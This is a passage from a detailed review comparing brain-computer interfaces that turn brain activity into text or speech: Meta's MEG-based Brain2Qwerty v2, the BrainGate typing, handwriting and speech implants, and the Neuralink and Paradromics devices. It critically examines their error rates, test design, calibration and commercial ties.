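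With the shortcut removed, the Oxford system had a WER of 65.6% on these requests, and 36.6% when it combined five recordings of each word. The second figure is slightly lower than v2's 39%, but the task was far easier because the listener was hearing the words, and the software was given each word's start time and had only 92 words to choose from.

### Were the test sentences new to the system?

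A decoder should be tested on sentences that were not in its training data. This takes some care with v2, because the training data came from nine people. If one volunteer typed a sentence for the training set and another typed the same sentence for the test set, v2 would be tested on text it had already been trained on, even though the recordings were different. Qwen3 could then reproduce the memorised sentence from a few correct letters. To prevent this, researchers have to keep every copy of a sentence in the same set.

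Neither the abstract nor Meta's announcement describes how the team divided the sentences, but there are some reasons not to expect a large problem. First, The Decoder reports that the sentences were far more varied than in the first study, so there should be fewer repeats. According to BCBL, each session of the first study used 128 different sentences. Second, the n-gram model reached a WER of 43% after learning its letter sequences from large general text collections, so it could not have memorised the volunteers' sentences. Memorisation by Qwen3 could therefore explain the last four points of improvement, but not most of the result.

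The encoder could also be a source of leakage, since it can learn spelling patterns from the training text. For the first version, Lévy and colleagues separately scored words absent from the training set. The same analysis for v2 would show how much the system depends on familiar text.

Outside researchers can't run that analysis because the v2 recordings are not public, although InfoQ and The Next Web reported that Meta had released them. With the recordings, another group could count the repeated sentences, calculate a WER for each of the nine volunteers and explain the puzzling 47.8% median. It could also feed artificial signals into the full system, and check whether Qwen3 made up the sentence "had she not fallen down the stairs" or had seen it in training.

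## Typing with implanted electrodes in university trials

The implant most similar to Brain2Qwerty is the typing system that Jude and colleagues presented in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2026. It also decodes finger movements aimed at the keys of a QWERTY keyboard, but its two users are paralysed and can only attempt these movements. The work is part of BrainGate, a group of US universities and hospitals that has tested implanted BCIs since 2004. Nine people were enrolled in its trial in April 2026, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *With new technology, paralyzed patients can communicate by thinking about typing* (2026).

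### From pointing to handwriting

Earlier BrainGate participants typed by steering a cursor over an on-screen keyboard. In 2017, *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* described a woman with ALS who answered questions this way at 24.4 correct characters per minute, or about 5 wpm. The fastest users of this method reached 40 characters per minute. Increasing the cursor's speed saves time only up to the point where decoding errors make the cursor uncontrollable.

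Willett, Avansino and colleagues (2021), in *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting*, more than doubled that speed by decoding attempted handwriting. Their participant, T5, was paralysed from the neck down by a spinal cord injury and had 192 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. He imagined holding a pen on ruled paper and attempted to print each letter on top of the last, and the decoded character appeared about half a second after he finished it. He wrote 90 characters per minute (18 wpm) with 94.1% accuracy before any language-model correction.

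Handwritten letters are easier to decode than pointing movements because they change direction. Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that one electrode measures activity between 0 and 1 at two moments, and the decoder has to distinguish four movements. If each movement produces steady activity, the best levels are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Neighbouring patterns then differ by ⅓ at both moments, so they are √(⅓² + ⅓²) ≈ 0.47 apart. If the activity can change between the two moments, the four patterns can be 0-0, 0-1, 1-0 and 1-1. The closest patterns are then 1 apart, so the same noise causes fewer mix-ups.

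T5's recordings fit this explanation. Willett and colleagues compared 16 letters with 16 straight strokes and measured how far each pattern of brain activity was from the one most like it. The distance was 72% larger for the letters. The letters' patterns varied only slightly more than the strokes' across the electrodes, but much more over time.

The handwriting study also shows how much a language model can help when the signal is good. T5's raw text had a CER of 5.9% and a WER of 25.1%. Applying a language model with a 50,000-word vocabulary afterwards cut the WER to 3.4%. The model could not produce words outside that vocabulary, so it changed "epidural" to "epidermal" and "sailfish" to "salt fish".

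When T5 answered open questions instead of copying sentences, he slowed to 73.8 characters per minute and his raw character error rate rose to 8.5%.

### Thirty finger movements

The typing system assigns each key to a different attempted finger movement. The participant tries to lift a finger for a key in the top row, press it down for the middle row, or curl it into the palm for the bottom row. To type "we", he tries to lift the left ring finger and then the left middle finger. Each finger, including the thumbs, has three keys, which gives 30 in total, enough for the 26 letters, a space and a little punctuation.

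Neither participant was a touch typist before he was paralysed. ScienceBlog's *The Brain That Learned to Type Again* describes the two men. T18, aged 48, has a complete spinal cord injury in the neck and can't move his arms or legs, but he can speak. T17, aged 33, has ALS, depends on a ventilator, and has lost his speech and almost all voluntary movement except in his eyes.

Surgeons implanted 384 electrodes in each man, each 1.5 mm long, in six arrays of 64. T18's arrays are all in the upper part of the precentral gyrus, a strip of cortex that controls movement, with four on the left side of the brain and two on the right. T17's arrays are all on the left. Two are in the same upper area, and the other four are further down, in regions that speech implants often use. The two upper arrays have 128 electrodes between them, which probably explains why The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural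 implant letting paralyzed patients type* lists only 128 for T17.

Before T18 typed any sentences, the researchers asked him to attempt the 30 movements one at a time. Hashimoto, Jude and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, used recordings of these attempts to train a network that picked the correct option from 31 (the 30 movements and no movement) 94.2% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. Signals from the right side mainly showed which hand he was trying to move, while those from the left carried more information about which finger and in which direction. That division may help explain how T17 could type with both hands with electrodes on only one side.

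### From spikes to text

Three connectors on the participant's head link the electrodes by cable to the recording equipment, which samples the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. Software keeps the fast part of the signal, where the spikes are, and takes two measurements from each electrode every hundredth of a second. One is the number of times the voltage passes a threshold, which approximates the number of spikes nearby. The other is the overall power of the fast signal. For T18, this gives 768 numbers each time.

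A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, turns these numbers into a probability for each key and for a blank. The researchers trained it with CTC because attempted movements don't produce recorded keystroke times. In the set-up that Hashimoto and colleagues describe, the network updates its output every 120 milliseconds, using the preceding 300 milliseconds of activity. The participant can type at his own pace, and the network outputs blanks when he pauses.

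The last stage is a 5-gram language model, which estimates how likely each item in a sequence is from the four items before it. It is far simpler than the Qwen3 model in Brain2Qwerty v2, but it receives much better input. In seven sessions with T18, the network's raw CER averaged 10.2%. If the errors fell at random, about 42% of five-letter words would contain at least one. (The same calculation gives 26% for T5's handwriting, close to the 25.1% that Willett and colleagues measured.) With the language model, T18's published WER is 1.6%. The language model clearly removes most of the mistakes, although the comparison is inexact because the 10.2% is an average over all seven sessions and the 1.6% is for his top speed.

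The keyboard layout makes a typing decoder's errors easier to correct. A handwriting decoder tends to confuse letters with similar shapes, such as "a", "o" and "u", and swapping these often produces another real word, such as "hot" or "hut" for "hat". A typing decoder tends to confuse neighbouring keys, and replacing the "a" in "hat" with any of its neighbours gives a non-word such as "hst", which is easy to repair. Some neighbouring keys do produce real words when swapped. For example, "i" and "o" are next to each other, so only the surrounding text can distinguish "in" from "on".

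| | T5, handwriting | T18, typing |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 192 | 384 |
| Speed (characters per minute) | 90 | 110 at best |
| CER before the language model | 5.9% | 10.2% on average |
| WER after the language model | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| When the language model ran | afterwards | during typing |

T18's raw output was worse than T5's, yet his final text was better. One likely reason is that his keyboard layout made errors easier to correct. However, T18 also had a different language model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the layout alone.

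### How well the two men typed

Nature Asia's *Developing a typing device for patients with paralysis* (2026) puts T18's best speed, 110 characters per minute (22 wpm), at 81% of the speed of an able-bodied person typing on a smartphone. Hashimoto and colleagues report that his average speed rose from 34 characters per minute in the first of the seven sessions to 91, over about two months. The raw error rate stayed between 8% and 14%, with no clear trend, and the decoder's design did not change. Most of the gain therefore came from T18 learning to type rather than from better software. His brain activity also became more compact as he sped up, but this is only a correlation in one participant.

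T17 reached 47 characters per minute, a little over 9 wpm. The study's abstract and the press releases give an error rate only for T18. The Brighter Side of News reports that the two men differed in error rate as well as speed, so T17's error rate was presumably higher. He had fewer electrodes in the area that worked so well for T18, and less practice at copying sentences.

The headline figures therefore come from the participant who can still speak. T17, whose condition is closer to that of the people who most need such a system, typed less than half as fast. ScienceBlog estimates that eye-gaze keyboards, which many people in his position use, allow perhaps a few words per minute, so his result could still be a real improvement. But one man's top speed is not enough to predict how fast another person with advanced ALS would type.

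According to the session list that Jude and colleagues released with their data, T18 copied 1,160 sentences and typed only 16 of his own. T17 copied 60 and typed 104 of his own, and the researchers checked with him what he had meant to write. T18's results are therefore strong evidence about copy typing but provide little evidence about conversation. T17's sentences show that a man who can't speak could use the system to write what he wanted.

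In both kinds of test, the on-screen keyboard lit up the most likely key in green as the participant typed. That may have been the only feedback during the copy tests because, according to the notes on the data, the screen showed no decoded text. The language model still updated its version of the sentence throughout.

The 30 keys don't include numbers, Shift or Backspace, so a user can't delete a mistake. Wexler reports in *Brain implant decodes finger moves so paralyzed patients can type* that the team plans to let users switch to other sets of keys, perhaps with attempted wrist gestures, and to connect the system to email and text-to-speech software. Passwords are a separate problem because the language model predicts ordinary English.

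Speech implants are already faster than typing implants. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that its user averaged 56 words per minute with a speech implant. Typing may still suit people who want more privacy or find a keyboard more natural.

### Calibration, home use and stability

Jude and colleagues found that as few as 30 calibration sentences could be enough for accurate decoding, though the participants recorded more. On days with copy tests, T18 typed 40 to 80 calibration sentences, and he had attempted almost 500 single finger movements before the first of those days. Each new session also added training data.

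Both men used the system where they lived, and Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) presents this as a sign of the system's potential for home use. These were research sessions, however, with cables running from the participant's head, and someone had to press a button at the end of each copied sentence. The sessions show that the system works outside a laboratory, but not that a user and a carer could run it alone.

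The signals change from day to day as the electrodes shift slightly or the brain changes, so the researchers recalibrated T18's decoder at every session. According to ScienceBlog, the decoder stayed usable for about seven days without recalibration, though its accuracy gradually fell.

In the handwriting study, skipping recalibration for two to seven days raised the raw CER to 11.1%. Using stored recordings, Willett and colleagues simulated a decoder that retrained itself on text the language model had corrected, which lowered the rate to 7.3% when sessions were no more than a week apart. Results from recordings don't always carry over to live use. The typing team hopes to use similar automatic updates so that users don't have to stop for calibration.

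T18's copy tests ended 107 days after his trial began, so they can't show whether he could type as well years later. Hahn (2026), in *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*, reports that most of the electrode arrays in 14 people continued to pick up intended movements, for up to 7.3 years. That is encouraging, but detecting an intended movement is easier than telling 30 finger movements apart.

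### Commercial interests

Several of the researchers have ties to companies that could profit from this work. Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Two People with Paralysis* discloses that Sergey Stavisky and Francis Willett, who co-wrote the typing study, are inventors on intellectual property that Stanford University has licensed to Neuralink and to Blackrock Neurotech, which made the electrodes in both studies. A research centre at the hospital also has a support agreement with Neuralink and several other companies, for which the senior authors Leigh Hochberg or Daniel Rubin give advice.

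Two of the handwriting study's authors, Jaimie Henderson and Krishna Shenoy, consulted for Neuralink, and Shenoy also advised CTRL-Labs, which belonged to Meta (then called Facebook).

These interests give the researchers a reason to present implants favourably, but outsiders can check the central results. Both teams released their neural recordings and code, and the typing dataset also includes the language model and all the decoder's output from the sessions. Other groups can use these files to recalculate the error rates, which they cannot do for Brain2Qwerty v2.

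## Decoding attempted speech with implanted electrodes

Speech implants use the same kinds of electrodes as typing implants, but surgeons place them lower on the precentral gyrus, in the area that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. The user tries to speak, and the software identifies speech sounds instead of key presses.

### From attempted speech to a synthetic voice

The most thoroughly tested speech implant belongs to Casey Harrell, an environmental activist with ALS who joined the BrainGate trial in 2023 at age 45. Surgeons at the University of California, Davis (UC Davis) placed four 64-electrode arrays in the left side of his brain. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes how the system works. As in the typing study, the software measures spikes and signal power at each electrode, which gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds. Every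 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns the latest numbers into probabilities for 41 options: the 39 phonemes of American English, silence, and the blank that CTC requires.

Phonemes suit this task better than letters because each phoneme involves a fairly consistent mouth movement. The letter "c" stands for different movements in "cat" and "city".

A language model then turns the phonemes into words by picking the most likely sequence from a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words. Phonemes alone don't determine the words, because speakers leave few pauses between words and some words, such as "write" and "right", consist of the same phonemes. The language model helps less when two readings are equally plausible. The sounds "p" and "b" both begin with closed lips and differ mainly in when the larynx starts to vibrate. If the network can't decide between "where are my pills" and "where are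 my bills", the language model can't do much better.

Each word appears on the screen as Harrell attempts it. When he finishes, the software decodes the whole sentence again with a larger n-gram model, and a large language model ranks the candidate sentences. Harrell can then have the text read aloud in a synthetic voice that resembles his own before ALS, though its tone doesn't indicate whether the text is correct.

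### From one wrong word in four to one in forty

The first speech decoder for a person with speech paralysis appeared in 2021 and had a 50-word vocabulary, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*. Two years later, a Stanford University team presented results from Pat Bennett, a woman with ALS who used a system with a 125,000-word vocabulary. After four months of twice-weekly sessions, she reached 62 wpm, which Stanford Medicine (2023) described as more than three times the previous record for a BCI. That is consistent with the 18 wpm that participant T5 had reached with attempted handwriting.

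Bennett's system got about a quarter of the words wrong. If the errors fell at random, only 13% of seven-word sentences would have no errors. In the same month, a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reported a similar error rate for a woman paralysed by a stroke, whose electrodes lay on the surface of her brain.

Harrell's first results followed in 2024, in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*. On the first day, 30 minutes of training data were enough for 99.6% word accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary. Expanding the vocabulary to 125,000 words on the second day lowered accuracy to 90.2%, even with another 1.4 hours of training data. With further training, accuracy rose to 97.5% and was still at that level more than eight months after the surgery.

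Harrell spoke more slowly than Bennett, at about 32 wpm according to epocrates' *Brain-computer interface enables patient with ALS to speak* (2024). Bennett's system therefore produced more correct words per minute, about 47 against 31, but her readers had to work out which words were correct. For Harrell, 32 wpm was still a large improvement on the 6.8 wpm at which people who knew his speech well could interpret it, and on the 6.3 wpm he typed with a head-controlled mouse. In BrainFacts' *How This AI-Powered System Aims to Cut Communication Lags*, Edward Chang, who leads the UCSF work, puts the usual speed of text-based assistive devices at 10 to 20 wpm.

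According to Scientific American, Harrell's better accuracy likely comes from his 256 electrodes, twice as many as Bennett has, and from software that recalibrates continuously as the signal changes.

Later work on stored recordings helps to separate the software's effect on accuracy from that of the rest of the system. In *MAS-BIT*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained one model on copied sentences from both the Stanford participant and Harrell, with a separate input layer for each. Like Brain2Qwerty v2, the model passes more than the encoder's first choice to its last stage. On sentences held back from training, the WER was 6.9% for the Stanford participant and between 3.6% and 3.9% for Harrell.

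The 6.9% comes from a different test than the original figure of about 25%, but the large difference suggests that the 2023 software missed much of the information in the signal. Nobody has shown that Bennett could get the same accuracy live. The same model makes nearly twice as many errors on Bennett's Stanford recordings as on Harrell's, so better software has not removed the difference in accuracy between them. Bennett has fewer electrodes, which may explain the difference, as may where they are placed or how she speaks.

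### Nearly two years of use at home

For the first 281 days after his surgery, Harrell could use the system only when a research assistant was there to set it up. The team then got the trial's rules changed, and his carers took over. They needed about 20 minutes a day to connect the equipment and start the software, after which he could use it for up to 19 hours without further help. His average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day.

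The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 and cover about the first 22 months after surgery. In that time Harrell used the system for more than 3,800 hours and communicated 183,060 sentences, or 1,960,163 words, at an average of 56 words per minute. He talked with his family and friends, wrote emails and text messages, and kept a full-time job. Once he no longer depended on a research assistant, he used the system on 364 of 397 days.

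According to the study's abstract, no researchers were present during the 3,800 hours. This is slightly overstated, because the total includes earlier supervised sessions, which account for about 300 hours going by the daily averages. That leaves roughly 3,500 hours of independent use. The total also includes time when the system was on but idle, since saying nearly two million words at 56 wpm takes about 580 hours.

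Harrell spent part of the remaining time controlling his computer. Although his electrodes are in the speech area, they also pick up activity linked to imagined hand movements, and a second decoder turns this into cursor movements. After the team added this feature, he used it for about two hours a day. A new cursor decoder, introduced on day 654, cut the daily calibration he needed to gain control from two minutes to less than one. He worked the system's own menus mostly by eye tracking rather than with the implant.

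His speed rose partly because he changed how he spoke. At first he made sounds as he attempted each word, but he later moved his face without using his voice, which he found less tiring. In periodic copy tests, the researchers measured both ways of speaking:

| | Speed | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying sentences aloud | 30.6 wpm | over 99% |
| Copying sentences silently | 49.7 wpm | 96.5% |
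| Free use at home | 56 wpm | unknown |

UC Davis Health's announcement, *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS*, quotes the neuroscientist Sergey Stavisky as saying that the system is 99% accurate and keeps up as Harrell speaks faster. The study gives some support for each claim, but not for both at once. Harrell reached 99% accuracy when he spoke aloud at about 31 wpm, while at nearly 50 wpm his error rate was 3.5%, which is still very good. The researchers think that brain activity may differ between voiced and silent speech in a way that affects the decoder.

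### What the 92% means

Harrell rated the sentences he produced in free use, and the announcement reports that he judged 92% to be accurate or mostly correct. The study breaks this down:

| Harrell's judgement | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Correct after he edited the text | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

He was strict about the first category and did not count a sentence as correct if he had tried to say "cat" and the screen showed "cats". He was much looser about the third, "mostly correct", which he used when at least about two thirds of the words were right. He could also choose "one word wrong", which the breakdown apparently counts as mostly correct. Sentences in this group included "very decision because you will see so many jokes" and "he was also creating a video game for killer whales".

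The ratings allow a rough estimate of the missing word accuracy. Harrell's sentences averaged 10.7 words. If errors fell at random, a WER of about 6% would leave 53.3% of sentences of that length free of errors. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult sentences, leaving more of the others correct, so the true WER was probably higher. By the same calculation, his 96.5% accuracy in silent copying would give 68% perfect sentences. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy was less consistent in conversation than in copy tests. Fatigue, speaking rate, topic and length all affected it. Harrell often ran several sentences together, and a single mistake meant that he could not rate the whole as correct.

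The Next Web's article on Brain2Qwerty v2 cited The Register for the claim that recent surgical work had reached 92% "sentence-level accuracy". This is very probably Harrell's rating, because the number matches, the home-use study had come out about two weeks before, and the article's next sentence describes a man with ALS who works full time with an implant.

If so, the phrase is wrong. The system got 53.3% of sentences exactly right, and Harrell's own edits raised that to 66.2%. The 92% includes tens of thousands of sentences with mistakes, so it isn't comparable to v2's 61%, which is the percentage of words that were correct. The implant is still far more accurate than v2.

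Harrell told the researchers that he pressed the wrong button for fewer than 1% of sentences, and he had reason to be careful because his ratings helped train the decoder. Outsiders cannot check the ratings because the team has kept the transcripts and brain recordings from his home use private to protect him. The copy-task recordings that MAS-BIT used are public benchmarks.

### Going straight from brain activity to voice

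Text appears on Harrell's screen about 160 to 240 milliseconds after the corresponding brain activity. Most of this delay comes from smoothing. The software averages each measurement with others just before and after it, so it has to wait for the later ones.

The synthetic voice takes much longer because it starts only when the sentence is complete. At 56 wpm, Harrell needs between 11 and 12 seconds to say a sentence of average length. With the newer of two networks, the final decoding then took a median of 1.2 seconds for sentences of fewer than 20 words and 5.2 seconds for longer ones. A listener who relies on the voice therefore hears the first word of an average sentence about 13 seconds after he attempted it. This delay affects anyone who can't see the screen, such as a person on the phone, and makes it hard for Harrell to interrupt or to tell a joke in time.

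A direct brain-to-voice system avoids the wait by predicting the sound itself. At each short step, a network estimates acoustic features such as pitch, and a synthesiser immediately turns them into audio. The audio can include the rise in pitch that makes "you're leaving" a question, which plain text loses. But the system has to produce each sound before decoding what follows, so a language model can't use the end of a sentence to correct the beginning.

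Two groups published systems of this kind in 2025. Littlejohn and colleagues called theirs "streaming", and Wairagkar and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Harrell's home-use study, called theirs "instantaneous". According to ALS News Today's *Researcher honored for AI brain implant that helps restore speech in ALS*, the UC Davis system captures intonation well enough for users to ask questions, emphasise words and sing.

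The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports two newer results that the UC Davis group prepared for the Society for Neuroscience conference in November 2026. In one, the system translated the brain signals of a 46-year-old man with ALS directly into intelligible speech. In the other, a 58-year-old trained singer who had gradually lost her voice to the disease sang a musical scale.

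An AI-generated summary above the newspaper story gives the delay as 10 milliseconds, which a speaker would experience as immediate. The summary also says that a reanalysis raised the intelligibility of the words to 94%. That figure probably doesn't describe what people heard while the man was speaking, because "reanalysis" suggests that the researchers processed stored recordings again, and the summary mentions experts who still want to see real-time tests.

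Intelligibility is also a different measure from word accuracy, because the listener does some of the decoding. A listener choosing the right sentence from a short list can manage with much less clear speech than one writing down every word. Until the researchers publish the details of the test, the 94% should not be compared directly with Harrell's 97.5% or 99%.

### Drift, disease and differences between people

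Jennifer Collinger, a neural engineer at the University of Pittsburgh, told Scientific American that the signals from an implant can change within minutes or hours. Harrell's system deals with this by retraining itself while he talks. After his first five or six sentences each day, it creates a new set of adjustments for that day. It then keeps training on new sentences he has confirmed, along with some from earlier days, and sets aside about a third of the new ones as a test. An updated decoder replaces the old one only if it does better on that test. Harrell can also choose to copy up to 20 calibration sentences in the morning.

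This method needs a user who can tell the software when a sentence is right. Harrell did this with his eyes or the cursor. A person who could control neither would have to rely on a carer or on a decoder that needs less correction.

The underlying signal held up well over the period of the study. More than 90% of the electrodes on each array still detected spikes after 19 months. The researchers also measured how much the signal at each electrode changed when Harrell went from rest to speech, and compared the resulting patterns *a* and *b* from different days by their cosine similarity:

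similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

A value of 1 means that the electrodes responded in the same proportions on both days, and 0 means that the patterns had nothing in common. For three of the four arrays, the average stayed above 0.6 even when the days were more than 18 months apart. The fourth array responded little to speech. Patterns with a similarity of 0.6 are still clearly alike, but they differ enough to explain why a decoder from the first month would need updating.

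Electrodes on the brain's surface may need less of this maintenance. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, a person with ALS used six spoken commands to operate computer applications for three months. The median accuracy was 90.59% without retraining or recalibration. This is evidence that the signal is stable, but it is weak evidence of how well such electrodes would handle a full vocabulary, because distinguishing six commands is much easier than decoding open conversation.

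ALS itself can also make an implant unusable. Scientific American describes a woman in the Netherlands, almost completely paralysed, whose surface electrodes let her select items on a computer and call a carer for more than seven years. She depended on them entirely for the last four, until the disease had destroyed so much brain tissue that she could no longer control the system.

Harrell could still move his mouth and make sounds, though few people could understand them. Chang warned in 2024 that this remaining ability might matter a great deal, and that Harrell's results may not carry over to people with more severe paralysis. The decoder also worked when Harrell later switched to silent speech, which partly addresses this concern, but he was still moving his face.

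The evidence also comes from very few people. The home-use study had one participant, and its researchers say they can't tell how far the results would apply to other people or other types of electrodes. Even a recent attempt to pool data across speech implants, which MAS-BIT cites, trained its phoneme decoder on only six participants. These studies show that near-perfect decoding is possible for someone with severe paralysis, but they are too small to reliably estimate another patient's chances of similar results.

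## What Neuralink and Paradromics have shown

In the university trials, cables run from sockets on the participant's head to equipment outside the body. Neuralink and Paradromics have built implants that sit entirely under the skin and send data wirelessly. In the autumn of 2026, each company reported that a person with a disease that impairs speech had communicated through its implant. These reports were company announcements and a conference talk, and they contain much less detail than the university studies.

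### The N1 implant

Surgeons place Neuralink's implant, the N1, in the skull, and a robot called R1 inserts its threads into the brain, as Silverman explains in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026). The threads are hair-thin strips of polymer that together carry 1,024 electrodes, according to *Clinical Study*, a page by Neuralink's competitor Paradromics. In June 2026, Neuralink reported its first operation in which the threads went through the intact dura, the tough membrane around the brain.

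A wireless link limits how much data the implant can send. The equipment in the BrainGate typing study samples each electrode 30,000 times a second. For illustration, 1,024 electrodes sampled at that rate, with 10 bits per sample, would produce about 307 million bits a second, far more than a Bluetooth connection can carry. Sending an 8-bit spike count from each electrode every 20 milliseconds would require only about 0.4 million bits a second. A chip that Neuralink presented in 2021 makes this kind of reduction possible because it can record from 1,024 electrodes and detect spikes in real time. The drawback is that the decoder can use only the measurements that the implant sends.

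The N1 has four times as many electrodes as Casey Harrell's implant, but it doesn't necessarily collect four times as much information. Neighbouring electrodes can pick up the same neurons, others may be too far from any active neuron, and threads can slip out of the cortex, as many did in Neuralink's first participant. Still, there seems to be more information to collect. In a preprint from January 2026, Neuralink researchers showed that estimates of how many independent patterns the motor cortex produces keep rising as they record from more neurons, though the extra patterns may not help to tell one word from another.

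### Cursor control and typing

The PRIME study tests whether people with paralysis can use the N1 to control computers and phones. Its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received the implant in January 2024. Reuters reported that Neuralink's trials grew from 12 people worldwide in September 2025 to 21 in January 2026, and Silverman quotes a company figure of more than 30 in November. These totals also cover other studies, including one with a robotic arm, so they don't show how many people have typed or spoken with the device.

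Neuralink usually measures cursor control in bits per second. A common formula for tests in which the user clicks on highlighted squares in a grid is

bit rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds,

where N is the number of squares. In a grid of 900 squares, each correct click is worth about 9.8 bits. Someone who makes 60 correct clicks in a minute therefore scores 9.8 bits per second. If 5 of the 60 are wrong, the score falls to 8.2, because each wrong click also cancels a correct one.

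People without paralysis typically score 8 to 10 with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and one Neuralink participant exceeded 10 within his first week. In October 2026 Neuralink reported a record of 11.32. The best users can therefore point and click about as fast as someone using a mouse.

Typing with a cursor is still fairly slow. On a 30-key keyboard, each keypress conveys about 4.9 bits, so 10 bits per second would give about 25 words per minute (wpm). This conversion is rough because keys are larger than the squares in a fine grid, and so easier to hit.

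In a different method, participants imagine finger movements that the software assigns to keys. Tesla North reported on 28 January 2026, the day Neuralink's update *Two Years of Telepathy* appeared, that participants with ALS had reached 40 wpm this way. That is almost twice the 22 wpm that participant T18 reached in the typing study.

T18's word error rate (WER) at that speed was 1.6%, whereas Tesla North gives no error rate for the 40 wpm. The error rate matters because most users can type faster if they accept more mistakes.

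The 40 wpm figure is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the software completed words for the users. Without word completion, 40 wpm takes 200 keystrokes a minute, which by the formula above is about 16 bits per second on a 30-key keyboard, well above the cursor record. Decoding separate fingers may be that much faster than steering a cursor, but word prediction could produce the same speed with fewer keystrokes. Until Neuralink publishes the test conditions, the figure is best treated as a sign that the method is promising.

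Along with the cursor record, Neuralink reported decoders that worked for weeks without recalibration, which may matter more for everyday use. The decoders relied on encoders trained on 50,000 hours of unlabelled brain recordings. In this approach, called self-supervised learning, a network typically learns by predicting parts of the signal that the software has hidden from it, so nobody needs to know what the user was trying to do. Implants that people use at home all day produce many such recordings. Meta's 90 hours of MEG data for Brain2Qwerty v2 are less than a five-hundredth as much, although they have the advantage of known sentences.

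### Speech in the VOICE study

Participants in Neuralink's speech trials have the same hardware as people who use its implant to control a cursor, according to techyes' *Neuralink bcis bet*. Recruitment began at a hospital in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and a US trial, VOICE (NCT07224256), followed in October at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists VOICE as an early feasibility study, a small trial that tests a device in people while its design can still change.

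VOICE is to enrol about six people who have lost the ability to communicate because of ALS, a spinal cord injury or a stroke, according to *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The primary outcome is the number of adverse events related to the device or the surgery over 12 months, and speech performance is a secondary outcome. Early trials normally put safety first, and NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* also describes Harrell's trial as a test of safety and feasibility.

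In March 2026 Neuralink released a video of Kenneth Shock, a VOICE participant with ALS, speaking through the implant. According to ForkLog's *neuralink patient plays world of warcraft using mind control*, the system uses the same basic method as Harrell's, turning phonemes into words and speaking them in a copy of the user's earlier voice. In September a second participant with ALS spoke a phrase, as the Russian technology writer Darth Sahara reported in *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026).

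Headlines about these videos often refer to imagined speech, as in Myle's *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*. Decoding purely imagined speech would be a bigger advance than decoding attempted speech. However, techyes says the device detects which muscle the user is thinking about moving, such as the tongue, which sounds more like attempted speech. The videos alone aren't enough to determine which kind the device decodes.

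Neuralink announced the first performance figures on 28 October 2026. It said one participant had reached 75 wpm in the first week of use, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and a WER of 5.8%, or about one wrong word in 17. Nader Pouratian, who leads the study, had presented the data at the annual meeting of the Northeast ALS Consortium.

If the figures prove accurate, this is an excellent start. Harrell's decoder had a WER of 9.8% on its second day with a vocabulary of the same size, and he spoke less than half as fast. The UCSF participant was slightly faster in 2023, at 78 wpm, but about a quarter of her words were wrong. Tesla North gives Neuralink's own target for conversational speed as 140 wpm, almost twice the 75 wpm that IT之家 describes in its headline as close to normal conversation.

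Several missing details could change how good the result looks. IT之家 notes that the company did not disclose the type of task, how text and voice output each performed, or how stable the results were. In *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, a Chinese commentary on the announcement, 老孙去也 (2026) asks whether 75 wpm was an average or a peak, whether the participant received the sentences in advance, and how accurate free conversation would be. The type of task probably matters most, because Harrell's decoder was less consistent in conversation than in copy tests.

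Neither Chinese article gives the amount of test data, which also affects how precise the result is. If the test consisted of 50 sentences of seven words, a measured WER of 5.8% would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 8%. With 1,000 such sentences, the range would narrow to about 5.3% to 6.4%. These ranges assume that word errors are independent, but real errors cluster, so the true uncertainty would be larger.

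The phrase "first week" is also unclear. IT之家 refers to the first week of use, while 老孙去也 refers to the first week after implantation. These may be different weeks, because patients usually need time to heal before a team starts working with the implant. The first week of use seems more likely. Either way, a result from one week can't show whether performance later improved or declined.

Neuralink is still developing the system with its users. The day after the announcement, it described a 72-hour visit in which its engineers built new features with a VOICE participant. The performance figures don't make clear how much help of this kind the participant had during the tests.

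### Paradromics and the Connexus implant

Paradromics, a company in Austin, Texas, began long-term human use of its Connexus implant in June 2026, when surgeons at Michigan Medicine operated on the first participant. Neuroscience News' *Clinical Trial Tests Fully Implantable BCI for Advanced ALS* describes the hardware as an array of 421 microelectrodes in the cortex, connected to a transceiver in the chest. Connexus has fewer than half as many electrodes as the N1. It has more than Harrell's implant, which already supports accurate speech with 256, so its electrode count does not prevent similar performance.

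The participant is a Michigan woman in her 60s with a progressive motor neuron disease. Her speech is severely slurred, but her husband can often understand her. Paradromics (2026) announced on 14 September that she had used Connexus to speak in real time, choosing her own words. The system turned her brain activity into text and synthetic speech. Her first sentence was "Okay, I have a lot to say". She then answered a question about what she would tell someone considering the operation, and talked with her grandchildren on the phone.

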